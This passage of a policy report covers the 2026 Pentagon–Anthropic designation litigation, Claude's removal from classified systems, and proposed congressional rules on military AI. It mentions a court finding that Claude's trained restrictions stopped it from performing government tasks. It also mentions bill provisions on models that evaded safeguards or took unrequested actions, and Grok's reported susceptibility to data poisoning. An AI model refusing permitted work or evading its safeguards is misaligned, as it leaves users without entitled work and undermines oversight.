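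She had more specific questions about how the military uses the models:

- whether AI helps select targets at any stage, which tools do so, and how the Pentagon checks the results;
- whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, including data it buys, or to choose Americans for surveillance;
- whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance;
- how the Pentagon tests competing models against each other before choosing one for a task.

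Warren asked separate questions about Reflection AI because it had not publicly released a model. She asked what criteria the company had met and whether any Pentagon official had communicated about the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or with anyone representing him. Her letter did not allege that he had intervened or explain his connection to the company. The selection criteria would be the most useful disclosure from the Pentagon, since a startup without a public product can still have a private one worth buying.

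Her March requests had produced no contract details, and no reply to the July letter is publicly known. Some answers came out in other ways. According to Kelly, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told the Senate in March that the military's use of Claude in Iran was "active right now". The litigation produced the Pentagon's written case against Anthropic, a four-page memo by Michael. The fullest public statement on targeting is the sworn declaration about Grok in the Memphis pollution case. Questions about Reflection, bulk data and the differences between the eight contracts still have no public answer.

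### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. It sued in federal district court in San Francisco over the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and over Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. It challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, where challenges under that law must be filed directly.

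| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | § 3252 | Temporarily blocked the designation and the orders |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | § 4713 | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | § 3252 and the Constitution | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | § 4713 and the Constitution | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

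In April, the judges had to decide who should bear the risk while the case continued. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did agree to hear the case quickly. On June 3 the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation, and Anthropic filed a second petition (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). The court combined it with the first.

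In August the district court found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company due process. Judge Rita Lin was particularly skeptical of the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. Michael had told the court that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but he dropped that claim a week later. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Michael had also emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

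A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that the Pentagon could not be sure it would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model causing a military operation to fail. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not in retaliation for its views on regulating AI.

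Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, a term that doesn't easily describe an American company with a security clearance, while Section 4713 refers to "any person". The judges also focused on different dangers. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, and Katsas stressed that a model can refuse a task without anyone accessing it, both of which are true. But the statutes' wording can't explain why the two courts also reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motives.

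The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

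### Claude's removal from classified systems

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products but missed the deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military had already switched its Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir that helps sort and analyze intelligence, to other models.

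Claude has very probably been removed from the classified systems where the military used it. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to a Korean account of its story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). A week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

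It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good as Claude. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He and Sankar both had reasons to present the switch as a success. Michael also argued that relying on one model was a mistake because the leading developer changes every few months, a point that holds regardless of the dispute.

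The government has not given up Anthropic's technology entirely. In April, news reports said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. In August, Lin noted that the government was still discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos and had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

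## Proposed laws on military AI and AI contractors

Congress began regulating the Pentagon's use of advanced AI before the break with Anthropic, though its first steps mostly concerned planning. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, has two sections on the subject.

Section 1533 required the Pentagon to form a cross-departmental team by June 1, 2026, to oversee how the department assesses AI models. The team has until June 2027 to write a common framework for judging a model's performance and security. That would give the department a way to check suppliers' claims about their products, though the assessors would still work for a department that is in a hurry to use the models.

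Section 1535 set a deadline of April 1, 2026 for creating an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its senior officials are to plan how the military should adopt and control AI more advanced than anything it now has, including systems that could match people at most intellectual work. Their report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon created either body on time. Their main products are not due until 2027, and neither section forbids any use of AI.

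### The bills of 2026

The Anthropic dispute and the war with Iran pushed senators toward firmer rules. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills, most from members of the Armed Services Committee.

| Bill | Sponsors | On the committee? | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin (D-Mich.) | Yes | Bans three uses of AI |
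| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand (D-N.Y.) | Yes | Oversight of high-stakes uses; incident reports from contractors |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons (D-Del.) and Jack Reed (D-R.I.) | Reed only | Reviews and testing before use, plus three bans |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) | No | A named commander answers for each engagement |
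| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly (D-Ariz.) | Yes | Weapons that people can supervise and stop |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Tom Cotton (R-Ark.) | Both | A study of AI's effects on troops' skills |

The sponsors mostly agree on nuclear weapons. Sen. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* would ban AI from launching or detonating a nuclear weapon and reserve that decision for the president. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the Coons-Reed bill, would ban AI from "the decision to initiate the launch". Gillibrand would go further and keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The difference could matter in a crisis, when a president might personally order a launch but choose from options generated by an AI model.

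The proposals differ more on domestic surveillance. Slotkin's office describes a flat ban on using the Pentagon's AI for domestic mass surveillance. The Coons-Reed bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", but the same sentence exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The restriction seems to cover the commercial data that worried Anthropic and Warren, but if the Pentagon can lawfully buy a dataset and search it, the exemption probably lets it use a model to do the searching. The bill's surveillance rule is therefore close to the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused.

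Schiff's *HALO Act* stands out because it covers both weapons that fire by themselves and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". For every engagement or class of engagements, the Pentagon would have to name a commander accountable under military and international law. That commander would keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*.

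The bills also differ in their requirements for reporting to Congress. The Coons-Reed bill would require an annual report to the defense committees until 2037. Gillibrand's bill would require notice of certain high-consequence uses, though the Pentagon could delay that notice if immediate disclosure would endanger national security. According to PolicyRisk's *S4656*, her bill would also require AI contractors to report some incidents within 72 hours and others within seven days. The defense secretary would then have another seven days to tell the Armed Services committees.

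### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It appears in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, last revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that let people exercise that judgment and requires senior officials to review the weapons, but it does not ban them.

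The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive has never clearly defined "appropriate". Leaving it vague is reasonable because a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, so nobody can approve each shot, while a strike on a building can usually wait for a person to check it. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken the rule. A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

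The Coons-Reed bill would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it malfunctions, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. Ranking weapons by danger is useful, but the bill does not specify what a person must do at either level. Its ban on lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment is therefore unclear about what it requires of that person.

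The bill would require the under secretary for research and engineering to review each system before the Pentagon starts building a prototype and again before troops receive it. Each approval would last three years. Emil Michael, who currently holds the post, also oversees the department's push to adopt AI, so he would be certifying systems that he is under pressure to field. The director of operational test and evaluation would provide a more independent check, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

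The Slotkin and Coons-Reed proposals would both allow exceptions for autonomous weapons that perform at least as well as those under human control. Slotkin would let the defense secretary waive her ban on autonomous killing in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a human operator's. Coons and Reed would exempt a weapon that no one continuously monitors if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defense committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This would give the Armed Services Committee unusually direct power, but it might not be enforceable. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement, ruling that Congress must pass a law to override an executive decision.

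Another exemption, for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", could matter more to the companies in this dispute. Read broadly, it might exclude a chatbot or an AI agent that helps plan attacks. The rest of the bill is clearly meant to have AI capabilities reviewed as well as weapons, so the broad reading is probably wrong, but the drafters could easily have ruled it out.

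### What the committee adopted

The Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 10, 2026, and approved it 18–9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The vote was on the whole $1.14 trillion bill, so it is a poor measure of support for the AI provisions. The Arms Control Association reported that the Republican majority put language based on the Coons-Reed bill into the draft it brought to the committee, which is better evidence of Republican support.

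That language became section 1647, which would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. The section would also prohibit three uses: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described it as the committee's first attempt at such regulation. Two of the three bans address the same dangers as the restrictions Anthropic had insisted on. If enacted, the bans would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

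Kelly's amendment helps clarify the vague phrase. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reported that the committee adopted his requirement that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Under the definition quoted by Just Security, a person must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that it follows the law, and understand the setting in which it operates. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which investigators would need after a mistaken strike.

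This improves on an undefined phrase, but it still permits a weapon to choose and attack a target on its own, as long as someone can stop it.

Section 1653 separately calls for regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. Section 1649 orders an assessment of how AI affects troops' skills and readiness, which is also the subject of the Kelly-Cotton bill. That bill would have the Pentagon find out which jobs AI changes most and when it makes people better or worse at them. These effects matter because an officer who has stopped practicing target analysis is less able to notice a model's mistake.

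In some respects the committee's text is weaker than the individual bills. It omits Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and the Arms Control Association found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. It also requires only a general chain of command, while Schiff's bill requires a named commander for each engagement. However, Just Security considers the text stronger for leaving out Slotkin's waiver.

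### Contract terms and supply chain risk

The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), deals much more with how the Pentagon buys AI than with how it punishes a supplier. None of its section headings mentions "any lawful use" clauses or the designation of an American company as a supply chain risk. Two sections cover related subjects: section 812 sets requirements for information about supply chain risk, and section 831 creates an office to coordinate how the Pentagon handles it.

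Section 1637 has much in common with the competition bill that Warren and Schmitt reintroduced in 2025. The Pentagon would have to hold a competition for each AI purchase, avoid lock-in and keep exclusive rights to government data. Suppliers would need express permission to use that data to train or improve their commercial products, and violators could be fined or lose the contract. This restriction would apply equally to every company, and it addresses Warren's worry about what xAI might learn from the Pentagon.

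The bill would impose the data rules through the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement regulations, which generally does not govern other transaction agreements. All four awards of July 2025 took that form, so the rules might not cover the deals that prompted Warren's questions unless the Pentagon wrote the same protections into such agreements. Officials could also exempt a contract on national security grounds, and would have to report the exemption only to the head of CDAO. Section 817 would add reporting on other transaction agreements, which could at least show Congress how often the Pentagon uses them.

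### Objections to new limits

The military's main objection is about speed. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that defense officials say US forces need AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. A review before every prototype and again before every deployment takes time, and commercial models change every few months. The Coons-Reed bill would reduce the delay somewhat by exempting close variants of an approved system from a new review and letting the under secretary postpone an updated legal review for a capability already needed in a conflict.

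Opponents can also argue that the new limits are redundant, because the Pentagon already has Directive 3000.09 and the laws of war apply to a strike whether or not a computer helped plan it. They can add that policy is easier to correct than a statute if the technology develops unexpectedly. That argument is somewhat persuasive for testing methods, which will certainly change, but much less so for nuclear launch, where nobody in this debate is asking for the freedom to let a machine decide. It is also in tension with Hegseth's case against Anthropic, which was that elected officials should set the limits.

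Autonomous weapons are a harder problem because a machine might make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier, in which case a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The evidence so far gives little reason for confidence that machines are more accurate. In early tests, the Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security. Those figures come from an older system, so they are weak evidence about today's models. They are a better argument for testing in realistic conditions than for a permanent ban.

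Other critics think the proposals do too little. None of the three bans in the committee's text covers the most common military use of frontier AI, helping people choose targets. If Grok suggests a target and an officer approves it, the bans do not prevent the strike. The testing and oversight rules might apply, but Just Security points out that the bills do not specify how much time or information the officer needs. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, although many people were presumably working at once.

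Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July that two Democrats and a Republican had proposed a House bill requiring commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The rule would last five years and exempt missile defense. It would slow the military down, which is part of its purpose.

### Where the 2027 defense bill stands

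None of these provisions is law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the NDAA 44–12 in June, according to MeriTalk, and the full House later passed it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version. As of early December, Congress had not finished the bill.

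It is too early to say which AI provisions will survive. In several recent years the Senate did not pass its own version of the bill and negotiators worked from the committee's text, so the lack of a Senate vote would not by itself remove section 1647.

The proposals before House and Senate negotiators overlap on some subjects. Section 1502 of the House bill would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the Senate committee wants a repository of failures and near misses. Section 1524 of the House bill would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on human responsibility, testing and intervention. It would also extend the directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force. That scope is broader than that of the Senate's bans, but the Pentagon would write the rules.

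The three bans look more vulnerable. Just Security describes the House's safeguards as "less prescriptive", and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. A plausible compromise would keep the reporting requirements and a revised directive but soften or drop the bans. Just Security thought it highly likely that at least some of the safeguards would become law.

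### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who also sits on the committee, proposed rules for the companies. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act closely resembles section 1634 of the committee's NDAA, and Banks has described his reporting measure as part of the defense bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Congress could still pass the separate bill if negotiators drop the section from the NDAA.

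The bill's sponsors want it for somewhat different reasons. Banks told Vincent that adversaries are trying to steal American technology and that the Pentagon should have "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Gillibrand was more worried that the department was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". One set of reports could serve both purposes, which helps explain why the bill has a sponsor from each party.

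Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. The companies would have to report a national security incident, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

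For serious flaws in a model or worrying behavior, the deadline would be seven days after the company discovers that the problem is material. The company would therefore have considerable control over when the seven days begin. A weakness like Grok's reported susceptibility to data poisoning might count, but xAI would presumably be the first to judge whether it was material.

Section 1634 would then require the defense secretary to notify the Senate and House Armed Services committees within seven days of receiving a report. With the 72-hour rule, the committees would learn of stolen weights within about ten days of the discovery, without anyone having to request the information. However, the security guidance in both measures is voluntary, so a company that reported poor protection against spies would not have to improve it.

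Whether the July 2025 awards meet the threshold depends on what "worth" means. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, twice the threshold, so a test based on the ceiling would cover all four companies. The Pentagon had committed just under $2 million to each company at signing, about two percent of the threshold, so a test based on that amount would cover none of them through these awards alone.

Vincent's account of the bill leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to a contract's ceiling or to the money actually committed. News reports usually give the ceiling as a contract's value, and the sponsors almost certainly mean to cover companies like OpenAI and Google, since a rule for large AI contractors would make little sense without them. A test based on committed money would also be easy to avoid, because the Pentagon could pay in small installments or divide the work among several agreements.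 The existing rule on notifying Congress about large prototype deals counts the expected cost "including options". Similar wording in the bill would remove most of the doubt.
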